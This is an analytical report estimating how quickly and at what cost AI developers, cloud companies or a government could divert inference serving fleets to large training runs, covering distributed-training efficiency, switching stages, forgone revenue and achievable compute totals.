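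Small sites cannot help train very large models, because each site must hold a full copy. At 32 bits per number, the weights and inner optimiser's records of a 72-trillion-parameter model take up 864 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 11,000 H100s with no room left for intermediate results. A site joining partway through would also have to download a copy, which would take about 12 minutes at 10 Tb/s and almost two hours at 1 Tb/s.

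Different types of chip are easier to combine than in synchronous training, because each learner can use a single type. Google tested this with four learners on TPU v6e chips and four on TPU v5p. The slowest learner was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and Google added a further 10 per cent of artificial variation. Waiting for all eight learners at every exchange reduced goodput to 84 per cent.

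Without waiting, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often merged the work of only one learner. A short grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 per cent.

Chip speeds may differ much more in a real fleet, though an operator can even out the learners by giving those with slower chips more of them. Google also tested only its own chips, so the results don't show whether chips from different manufacturers can be combined, which is a harder problem.

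### The gap to a frontier run

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found the same gap between frontier training and training over the internet in December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished. Its survey estimates that the compute used for training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

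Epoch AI considers training over the internet at frontier scale technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth. But it doubts that independent groups will catch up this decade, mainly because they cannot assemble enough chips. A company with a large serving fleet does not have this problem, because it already has the chips.

The method may also work less well at a much larger scale. Epoch AI itself expects some of the techniques to fail, since many remain untested in large runs or in combination. Most of the favourable comparisons come from Google, which developed the method, and involve models with at most 10 billion parameters. Other researchers have had worse results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* discusses work by Acker and colleagues (2025), who found that their version of DiLoCo produced a weaker model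 than data parallelism and that post-training did not close the gap.

No frontier developer has said that it trained a leading model this way. That is only weak evidence against the method, because a company planning a run years ahead can lay dedicated fibre at modest cost and avoid the method's inefficiency, which could waste a tenth or more of the computing. A company that suddenly decided to use its serving fleet would not have time to lay new fibre, so it would have more reason to accept that waste.

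### How much of the computing a fleet would keep

These results give values for e, the efficiency retained when a run spans several sites. The table assumes one replica per site and links fast enough that exchanging data doesn't slow the run. The first estimate takes the losses that Charles and colleagues measured for the largest model they tested with each number of replicas, and converts them into compute. The second applies Epoch AI's estimate that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute.

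| Sites | e from measured losses | e from Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 16 | no measurement | 0.58 |

Reasonable central values for e are 0.8 with four large sites and 0.7 with eight. A cautious planner might use 0.5 for either, to allow for the thousandfold gap between the tests and a frontier run. Dividing a site into several learners would limit the damage from failures, but the added replicas would lower e.

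The choice between DiLoCo and synchronous training depends on the bandwidth between sites. At 400 Tb/s, synchronous training retains about as much of the computing power as DiLoCo, so DiLoCo has little advantage. At 10 Tb/s, synchronous training of a large mixture-of-experts model retains less than a tenth of it, and DiLoCo is clearly better even at its cautious value.

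## How quickly could a fleet switch from serving to training?

An operator can switch one serving machine to training within minutes. Moving most of a large fleet onto a single training run takes much longer, because the operator must find and fix the faults that appear when machines work together for the first time. A well-prepared operator could probably reach steady training in 4 to 16 days, while one that improvised would more likely need six weeks to five months. These ranges are judgements, because no company has published an account of such a switch.

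### Switching one machine

To take a machine out of service, the operator stops sending it new requests and lets it finish the ones it has. This usually takes seconds or minutes, but it can take longer if an AI agent is partway through a long task. The operator then replaces the serving program with the training software, loads the model weights and optimiser state, and assigns the machine to a group of chips that will together hold one copy of the model.

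These steps can be quick. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) timed a similar change on a test system with 64 chips. Saving a training job's progress, stopping it, restarting it on other servers and reloading its data took 63 seconds on average. No job used more than 16 chips, so a frontier training job would take longer.

Fast storage would keep the loading time short even for a very large model. DeepSeek keeps its training data, checkpoints and stored context from users' conversations in one file system, so a machine switched from serving to training can already reach the data it needs. On a cluster of 180 machines, the system read about 7.3 terabytes per second. At that speed, reading the 864 terabytes of weights and optimiser state for the 72-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier would take about two minutes.

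### Moving machines every night

DeepSeek makes this switch every night, moving some of its serving machines to research and training. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, it served its two main models on an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or roughly 1,800 chips, nearly as many as it used to train DeepSeek-V3. The chips do most of their arithmetic in the same 8-bit format for both serving and training.

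Researchers were studying how to lend serving machines to training jobs before today's fleets existed. *Aryl* describes a scheduler, developed partly at ByteDance, that lends out idle serving machines and takes them back when user demand rises. It also lets some jobs use more or fewer machines as availability changes. In a simulation based on 15 days of real records, with more than 50,000 jobs, the average wait before a job started fell from 51 minutes to 33, and the average completion time fell from 4.6 hours to 3.1. Lending alone achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in waiting time and three-quarters of the reduction in completion time. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the study, reports almost the same gains.

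Lending was harder then in one respect, because the serving chips were much weaker than the training chips. Three serving servers did the work of one training server, and only 21 per cent of jobs could run on any type of chip. Large fleets now mostly use chips that suit both purposes. But lending was easier in another respect, because the scheduler's jobs were small and independent. Even so, the scheduler interrupted about one job for every ten that users submitted. A large synchronous run that lost half its machines every morning would face long delays.

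The daily cycle in demand suggests how much capacity a company could free without turning users away. In the cluster that *Lyra* describes, serving occupied 42 per cent of the chips at the quietest hour, 95 per cent at the busiest, and about 65 per cent on average. If OpenAI's 870,000 H100e followed the same pattern, and the company always kept 5 per cent spare, as at the busiest hour, it could free about 460,000 at the quietest hour and 260,000 on average. The real figures are probably lower, because having users in many time zones evens out demand, and a company short of capacity can sell what would otherwise sit idle in quiet hours.

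### The transfer of Colossus 1

The clearest recent example of a whole site switching went the other way, from training to serving. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX to use Colossus 1 dates from 6 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs there within the month, and said they would serve its Pro and Max subscribers. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed a slower schedule, with capacity increasing through May and June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. Neither company said when the site first answered a user's request, but based on these schedules the handover probably took between a few weeks and two months.

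Much of the preparation had happened before the agreement. Elon Musk, quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Anthropic already trained and served Claude on Nvidia GPUs as well as on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it did not have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware. It presumably still had to install that software, connect the site to its request-handling system and protect its model's weights in another company's building.

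The hardware may have needed little change. xAI described Colossus as suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference in an announcement reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a choice between using its computing capacity for its own AI and selling access to other companies.

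Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* offers a different explanation for the lease. Citing an investment bank, it argues that Colossus 1 was poor at training because it mixed three generations of chips, and that this is why xAI's utilisation was only 11 per cent. The mixture alone could not have had so large an effect. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted about 200,000 H100s and H200s at the site, which do arithmetic at the same speed, and 30,000 faster GB200s. Even if every chip got the same amount of work and the GB200s waited for the rest, the site would have run at 84 per cent of its combined speed. Also, according to The Information, the 11 per cent figure covered about 500,000 GPUs, more than twice the number at Colossus 1.

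The transfer is a poor guide to how long a switch from serving to training would take. A serving site can start with one working server and add others as they become ready, but a synchronous training run needs thousands of machines working at the same time. Colossus 1 would also be easier to switch back to training than most serving sites, because xAI built it as a training cluster with the necessary network. The case does show that a company can take over a site with more than 200,000 chips and put it to a new use within about two months.

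### The stages of a large switch

The table gives the estimated time for each stage, for a fleet with several hundred thousand H100e. The prepared operator has already pooled the same machines in rehearsals and has its software, data and training plan ready. The improvising operator has done none of this. The estimates assume that both already have suitable networks. A full retrofit could add three to nine months.

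| Stage | Prepared operator | Improvising operator |
|---|---|---|
| Decide and obtain control | hours to 2 days | 3 days to 4 weeks |
| Move or refuse user traffic | hours to 1 day | 2 days to 2 weeks |
| Load software and data | hours to 1 day | 3 days to 2 weeks |
| Test the pooled machines | 1 to 4 days | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Start the run | hours to 1 day | 1 day to 1 week |
| Reach stable utilisation | 2 days to 1 week | 2 to 8 weeks |

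The improvising operator would also need one to three months to prepare its data and training plan, but it could do most of that work during the first four stages.

Obtaining control is quick for a company that already directs its chips, but can be very slow for one that has leased them out. SpaceX, for example, would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice under their agreement. Musk has said that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. If the contract includes such a right, using it could be faster, but Anthropic might dispute the grounds.

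A company can reduce traffic almost as soon as it decides to. Anthropic changed several of its usage limits on the day it announced the Colossus deal, and it could presumably lower them just as fast. Withdrawing a service usually involves notice, though it can be short. On 5 May 2026, xAI gave customers ten days' notice that it would shut down several models. Willison asked whether they had been running on Colossus 1, but there is no evidence that they were.

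The operator could empty and test one site at a time while the others continued to serve users. This would disrupt service less than freeing all the machines at once, but the switch would take longer.

### Testing the pool

A sensible test first checks that each chip calculates correctly, then tests data exchanges within a server, a rack and a building, and finally between sites. At each scale, the operator trains a model whose results it already knows. If the model's error falls more slowly than it should, some part of the system is faulty even though nothing has crashed.

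Small tests miss faults that are rare on any one chip. At the rate of interruptions in Llama 3's training, a test on 1,000 chips would be interrupted about once every two days, and a run on 870,000 chips every three and a half minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, the large run would make almost no progress. A fleet of newer, faster chips with the same capacity would have fewer interruptions because it would need fewer chips.

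Dividing the pool into independent groups eases this problem. With eight equal groups, each would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Ten-minute recoveries would leave 64 per cent of the time for training, and the three-minute recoveries that Salpekar and colleagues propose would leave 89 per cent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives a similar rule of thumb, in which a run with eight learners loses about as much time to failures as a one-learner run with an eighth of the chips. Each group would have roughly 109,000 chips, close to the number Meta has already used in one run.

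New data centres suggest how long it takes to get a large cluster working. In notes on Colossus 1, Lockwood cites Nvidia as saying that construction took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The first jobs may have used only part of the cluster, so it may have taken longer than 19 days before the whole site could work on one run. HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that such a system normally takes a year to get working after delivery.

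Cloud companies have become faster at this work. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from newly received hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Part of that time went to installation, and a serving fleet's hardware is already installed. But a paying customer can start using a small part of a new cluster, so CoreWeave may not have had to show that all the machines could work together on one job.

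### Reaching a steady speed

Once the run starts, engineers still have to find out why some chips are waiting. They may need to change how they divide the model among chips, move work away from slow machines, or rewrite the software that exchanges results between chips. A run can therefore spend its first days or weeks well below its eventual speed.

xAI's 11 per cent is a warning about how low utilisation can fall in a large fleet, but it is not a measurement of one run. The Information explains that training creates bursts of activity, followed by quieter periods while researchers study the results. A researcher at a rival company told the publication that most of xAI's competitors had difficulty exceeding 40 per cent.

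A short training run can lose much of its output if utilisation improves slowly. If utilisation rose steadily from 0.11 to 0.35 over 30 days, the fleet would do only as much work in that time as it could do in about 20 days at 0.35. The loss would matter less in a run of several months.

An operator can also start training before every site is ready, because learners can join a Decoupled DiLoCo run partway through. Suppose a fleet has eight equal sites and one becomes ready at the start of each week. After eight weeks, the sites would have contributed 56 per cent of the computing time available if all eight had started in week one. Waiting for the last site would have left only one week of training, or an eighth of that computing time.

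### Data and a tested recipe

Working machines are of little use without a training recipe, which covers the model's design, the mix of text, the batch size and the settings that control how fast the weights change. Developers test these choices on smaller models because a poor one may become apparent only after days of expensive training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, for example, explains that DeepSeek had already validated the model's attention method and expert design in DeepSeek-V2. The company still added two new features to DeepSeek-V3, one to balance the work among experts and another to train the model to predict several tokens at once.

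Each trial can be fairly small. If the full run would occupy the whole fleet for 30 days, a trial with 1 per cent of its compute would take three days on a tenth of the fleet. But engineers need the results of one trial to choose the settings for the next, so a series of trials can take weeks even when chips are plentiful.

A large fleet also uses up text quickly. At a utilisation of 0.35, 870,000 H100e could train a model with 4 trillion active parameters on about a trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training set, 14.8 trillion tokens, would last two weeks. With 400 billion active parameters, the fleet would use it up in less than a day and a half. An improvising operator would therefore have to collect and clean much more text, reuse the text it had, with diminishing benefit, or train a far larger model than it had tested.

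Continuing to train an existing model avoids part of this work, because the design exists and the serving machines already hold a copy of the weights. Reinforcement learning suits serving machines, but it still needs many problems and reliable ways to score the answers, which also take time to prepare.

### What preparation saves

By the table's estimates, preparation would typically save one to five months. It would also reduce the time that chips were unavailable to users. The prepared operator would withhold them for 3 to 12 days and the improvising operator for 4 to 15 weeks, counting from the first test of the pooled machines until the run reached a stable speed.

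Most frontier laboratories are somewhere between the two. They usually have data and a recipe for their next model, and their engineers already manage large runs, but they may never have tested their serving machines as one pool. Such a laboratory could probably reach steady training in three to ten weeks. Rehearsals would remove much of the remaining delay. Four two-day rehearsals a year with the whole fleet would take about 2 per cent of its time, and the operator could schedule them for periods of low demand.

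An unprepared laboratory could also save time by accepting a less efficient run. Using eight groups of a familiar size instead of four larger ones might lower the efficiency retained from 0.8 to 0.7, by the earlier estimates. A 60-day run would then take almost 69 days, which is worthwhile if the smaller groups save more than nine days of testing.

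## What revenue would a firm give up by diverting its serving fleet?

OpenAI would have given up about $1.6 billion in revenue if it had diverted its whole serving fleet to training for 30 days at the end of 2025. At late-2026 revenue, the loss would be about $4 billion for OpenAI and $5.5 billion for Anthropic. Diverting the first 30 per cent of a fleet would probably reduce immediate sales by no more than an eighth of these amounts, because a company can start with chips that are idle or serving free users. After a full diversion, a company could lose more from customers who never came back than from the month of missed sales.

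### What counts as a loss

The cost of a diversion is

loss = revenue forgone − costs avoided + lasting losses

A firm that diverts its serving fleet to training gives up what users would have paid during that time. It also loses later sales to customers who leave, and it pays any penalties for interrupted service.

Diverting the fleet would save the company little. Each H100e draws about 1.1 kilowatts, plus a fifth more for cooling, so at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. The company would save that money only by switching the chips off, since training uses at least as much power as serving.

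The company also has to keep paying for the chips. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon commit it to spending at least $114.5 billion and $110 billion, respectively, over seven to ten years, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes these minimums however much it uses. A company that owns its chips has already paid for them, and they age whether they serve users or train a model.

Some selling costs fall when sales fall. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. If it stopped serving, it would save some of that 19-cent difference, mainly the cut that cloud companies take for reselling its models. Anthropic's savings might offset up to a fifth of the lost revenue.

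### The average case

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to a blog post by its chief financial officer that Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* summarises. With 870,000 H100e serving users,

$20 billion ÷ (870,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.60 per H100e-hour

The whole fleet would have earned about $1.6 billion over 30 days. That total depends only on revenue, but the hourly figure also depends on the size of the serving fleet, and could range from $2.10 to $3.60 across the fleet estimates. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* gives a slightly higher revenue figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025, which would raise the 30-day loss to just under $1.8 billion.

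The operator starts losing revenue when it withdraws the chips from users, before the run reaches full speed. At $55 million a day, a prepared operator would lose $0.2 to $0.7 billion during the 3 to 12 days it needs to test and tune its fleet. An improvising operator would need 4 to 15 weeks and lose $1.5 to $5.8 billion before the run was stable.

Revenue figures for late 2026 are less certain. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, that number apparently included gross revenue from partnerships with other companies, and documents shared with investors put annualised revenue close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, also gives $50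 billion for the end of November.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 come from its stock-market filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion. The third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion comes from a press report, which Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes to Bloomberg.

| Case | Revenue per year | Serving fleet, million H100e | Revenue per H100e-hour | Revenue forgone in 30 days | Source of the revenue figure |
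|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.87 | $2.60 | $1.6 billion | company statement |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | $50 billion | 2.3–3.5 | $1.60–2.50 | $4.1 billion | investor documents and unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $46 billion | 0.7 | about $8 | $3.8 billion | stock-market filing |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $67 billion | 1.0 | about $8 | $5.5 billion | press report |

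The 2026 fleets are projections based on the fourfold growth that Epoch AI expects. The projection for Anthropic also assumes a serving share of 34 per cent, the upper estimate for the first half of the year.

Profit margins, which don't depend on fleet estimates, also suggest that Anthropic earns far more per chip than OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers and at most $0.6 billion on free users, so it earned about $5.40 for each dollar of serving cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2025, the share of revenue left after serving costs, at 33 per cent, which works out to about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of serving cost.

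OpenAI would lose more than that 33 per cent, about $540 million, from a month's diversion, because the other 67 per cent mainly pays for chips, and OpenAI would still owe that money. The $540 million is the extra cost of using serving chips for the run, compared with renting additional chips at the price OpenAI was already paying.

### Rental prices in 2026

Renting extra chips cost less at the start of 2026 than later in the year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on data from Silicon Data, puts the rental price of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. The price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so its later price is about $2.50 per H100e-hour.

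On-demand chips cost more. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50. Chinese prices were lower. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* lists a Beijing bid of 88,000 yuan a month per H100 server, or roughly $2.20 per chip-hour at eight chips per server.

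Press accounts differ on how much H100 prices rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35 per cent increase between January and October, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 54 per cent, although both cite the same data provider. The Russian article adds that prices first fell about 23 per cent below their January level, so the best time to rent was the first quarter.

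Large developers on long contracts pay less than these prices. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate to 7 million H100e during 2026, its planned computing budget of about $50 billion would come to about $1.50 per H100e-hour.

### The price of Colossus

Anthropic's lease from SpaceX is the best public evidence of what it costs to rent a large block of chips at short notice. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison.

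If the lease covered only Colossus 1's 280,000 H100e, Anthropic paid about $6.10 per H100e-hour. The price would fall to $3 if the lease also covered enough of Colossus 2 to bring the total to 570,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium, but neither Anthropic nor the lessor has disclosed how much of Colossus 2 was included.

The companies later enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, find from the two companies' filings that the payment rises to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At $3 an hour per H100e, that would pay for about 1.4 million H100e, as much as SpaceX had at both sites in mid-2026.

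Anthropic also buys computing for shorter periods when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. According to its filing, this usually costs more per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these purchases came to $5.0 billion in a single quarter. In 2025, unexpected demand forced OpenAI to buy expensive capacity at short notice. According to The Decoder, this was one reason its margin fell below the previous year's 40 per cent.

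### Revenue compared with rent

A company that earns more from a chip than it would pay to rent another one should rent chips for a training run rather than divert its serving fleet. Anthropic was in this position in 2026, when it earned about $8 of revenue per H100e-hour and rents were $3 to $6. Diverting its fleet would make sense only if it couldn't rent enough chips in time.

If a chip earns less from serving than it would rent for, serving is a poor use of it, and diverting it to training costs less than renting a replacement. OpenAI may have been close to this position in late 2026, when its average revenue per chip was an estimated $1.60 to $2.50 and market rents were around $3. But the revenue estimate is based on a forecast of OpenAI's fleet, and its own contract price was probably well below the market rate.

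Rental prices are also a poor guide to the cost of renting a whole fleet. They mostly reflect much smaller orders, whereas 870,000 H100e was over 5 per cent of all the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Other companies had already committed much of the rest under long contracts. Trying to rent that many chips at once would push the price up, perhaps to the level Anthropic paid for Colossus or higher.

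### What a company would cut first

Average revenue per chip overstates the cost of a small diversion, because a company can choose which work to drop. It would start with capacity that is idle at night. If OpenAI's users followed the daily pattern of the ByteDance cluster described earlier, this idle capacity alone could average 30 per cent of its serving fleet, though the real share is probably much lower.

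The company could next divert the capacity that runs batch jobs. Customers submit these jobs for completion within hours instead of seconds, usually at a discount, so the company can delay some of them at little cost. If the delay outlasted the agreed deadline, the company would start to lose the revenue from those jobs.

A firm could divert more capacity from free users. At Anthropic they accounted for up to 21 per cent of serving costs in the first half of 2026. OpenAI had 910 million weekly users early that year, most of whom did not pay, so free users may have taken up a larger share of its fleet than of Anthropic's. Free users do bring in some revenue through advertising, which at OpenAI had reached an annualised $3 billion by late 2026, about 6 per cent of the company's total revenue.

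A company can also answer more of its requests with smaller models, which need less computing per token, or tighten its rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use. When Anthropic gained Colossus 1, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding product and ended extra restrictions at busy times. It also let its largest developer accounts submit 10 million tokens a minute instead of 2 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. Revenue had grown rapidly under the old limits, so restoring them would free capacity without an immediate collapse in sales.

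How quickly tighter limits reduce revenue depends on how customers pay. OpenAI earns most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, and subscribers who reach a limit have already paid for the month. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay per token, according to *Anthropic's IPO* in Daily Sabah, so it loses revenue as soon as it turns a request away. Demand already exceeded Anthropic's supply, so it probably had less idle capacity to divert. Either company could recover part of the loss by raising prices for the remaining capacity.

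### A rough cost curve

The table gives estimates of what a 30-day diversion would have cost OpenAI at the end of 2025. These are based on the assumption that the least valuable 10 per cent of serving brought in at most 2 per cent of revenue, and the least valuable 30 per cent brought in between 3 and 12 per cent. If every chip had earned the average, diverting 10 per cent of the fleet would have cost $160 million in revenue, and diverting 30 per cent would have cost $490 million.

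| Share diverted | H100e | Main cuts | Revenue forgone in 30 days | Lasting losses over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87,000 | idle capacity, batch jobs, some free use | up to $30 million | little |
| 30% | 260,000 | most free use, lower limits, smaller models | $50–200 million | $0.2–1 billion |
| 100% | 870,000 | all serving | $1.6 billion | $2–8 billion |

The last column assumes that 1 to 5 per cent of annual revenue does not return after the 30 per cent diversion, and 10 to 40 per cent after the full one. These shares, like those for revenue forgone, are judgements, because no large developer has shut off its users for a month.

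On these estimates, diverting the first 10 per cent of the fleet costs at most 50 cents per H100e-hour, far less than renting an H100 in January 2026. Diverting 30 per cent costs between 30 cents and $1.10 in immediate revenue. Including lasting losses from customers who leave raises the range to $1.30 to $6.40, so the choice between diverting and renting depends on how many leave. Beyond the first 30 per cent, each additional H100e costs about $3.30 to $3.60 an hour in immediate revenue alone, so a company would want to rent that capacity instead if it could.

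Customers leave when a service becomes unreliable. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that some Claude users who kept reaching their usage limits moved work to OpenAI's Codex, which was offering deals to attract them. A complete shutdown would force every customer to find a substitute, and some would keep using it after service resumed.

Losing a few large customers could be expensive. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can reduce their spending at any time. If one of the five left for a year, Anthropic would lose about $3.3 billion, assuming that customer spent the group's average and revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate. That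 is 60 per cent of what Anthropic would lose by serving no one for 30 days.

The loss would be larger if that customer's spending had been about to grow. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were now spending about $900. Penalties for interrupted service would probably add less, because service agreements usually give customers a capped credit against their bills.

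### Whether lost revenue would deter a diversion

Both developers could afford to lose a month's revenue. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. A full 30-day diversion would cost either company 3 or 4 per cent of what it held, not counting any lasting losses.

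OpenAI has more reason to worry about its investors. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. Investors closely follow its annualised revenue, which often projects one month's sales over a year, so a month without serving would make the figure almost meaningless. Some investors became more concerned about the company's finances when revenue merely stopped growing in October and November 2026.

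OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept applying that ratio, a permanent loss of 1 per cent of revenue would cut its value by $12.5 billion, three times the sales forgone in a month of full diversion. A company that needs to raise money soon therefore has a strong reason to avoid a full diversion, but much less reason to avoid a small one that customers barely notice.

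A better model could also earn back the lost revenue. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a disappointing successor came out. If management expected a large run to restore the company's lead, it might think the run was worth a month's revenue.

Anthropic already gives up revenue by using most of its chips for research and internal work. That computing cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If those chips had earned as much per dollar of cost as the chips used for serving, they would have brought in another $32 billion, or more than $5 billion a month. The true amount is lower because additional customers would probably have paid less. Still, the company doesn't put current sales ahead of everything else.

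A cash-rich cloud company depends less on investors, but breaking a lease could cost it far more than a month's rent. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google through July 2033 total $114.5 billion, an average of about $1.3 billion a month. Anthropic can end the contract if Google commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, so taking back the chips for a month could put most of that total at risk.

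Chips that support a cloud company's own products may be even more expensive to divert. Meta's advertising revenue is over $28 per H100e-hour for the chips behind its core business, though Meta would still sell many advertisements without the best recommendation systems. It would probably divert chips from its chatbots first.

Lost sales would deter a government least, because the companies would bear the losses unless the state compensated them. OpenAI and Anthropic together would forgo about $9.6 billion in sales over 30 days, roughly 1 per cent of annual US defence spending. A government would have more reason to worry about the businesses and hundreds of millions of people who use these services, since many of them would lose more in value than they pay for them.

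## How large a run could a laboratory, a cloud company or a government assemble?

A laboratory with OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could have carried out a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly three times the size of the largest known run. A cloud company on Google's scale could have done about twice as much as the laboratory, and a government that pooled the chips of the largest American companies about eight times as much. Low utilisation could cut any of these figures by more than half. The laboratory could also have done a run of the same size without turning away users, by putting all its research chips on it. Adding the serving fleet would at most have doubled that, and so would waiting six months for new chips.

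### The combined estimate

The table applies the earlier formula, C = N × P × a × u × e × t, to 90-day runs. Here a is the usable share of the chips, u is utilisation averaged over the whole run, including time lost to failures, and e is the efficiency retained across sites. The 90 days exclude start-up time, which is three to ten weeks for a typical laboratory.

| Case | N, million H100e | a | e | u | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
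|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, low | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 |
| Laboratory, central | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| Laboratory, high | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
| Cloud company, low | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |
| Cloud company, central | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| Cloud company, high | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 16 |
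| State, low | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| State, central | 10 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 27 |
| State, high | 12 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 55 |

The laboratory estimate is for OpenAI and uses the range of serving fleet sizes estimated earlier. Anthropic's fleet of around half a million H100e would give a run of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the other inputs at their central values.

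The cloud company resembles Google, which had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s in operation. Subtracting roughly a million for DeepMind's research leaves 2.4 million. The central case lowers this to 2 million because some of Google's cloud customers were already using their chips for training. The low case assumes that Google doesn't take any chips from outside customers, and the high case assumes that DeepMind's research used fewer chips than estimated.

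The estimate for the state is based on the chips held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these companies together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or 8.5 to 11.4 million of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation. The central figure of 10 million is larger than the reserve in the strict sense because it includes chips that were already used for training or research. The low case assumes that the state leaves half of the chips with their current users.

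China would have much less to pool. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025, put the country's share of world AI computing at around 12 per cent and predicted that this share would become a single national effort. Twelve per cent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 is 1.4 to 1.9 million H100e. With the central values used for the cloud company, those chips would produce 2.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

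The central value of *a* deducts 5 per cent for inference-only chips and 11 per cent for spares. The figure for spares comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To train a model with 501 billion parameters, the company used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest ready to replace any that failed. In the low case, 15 per cent of the chips are inference-only, and about 30 per cent of the remainder are spares or lack a suitable network.

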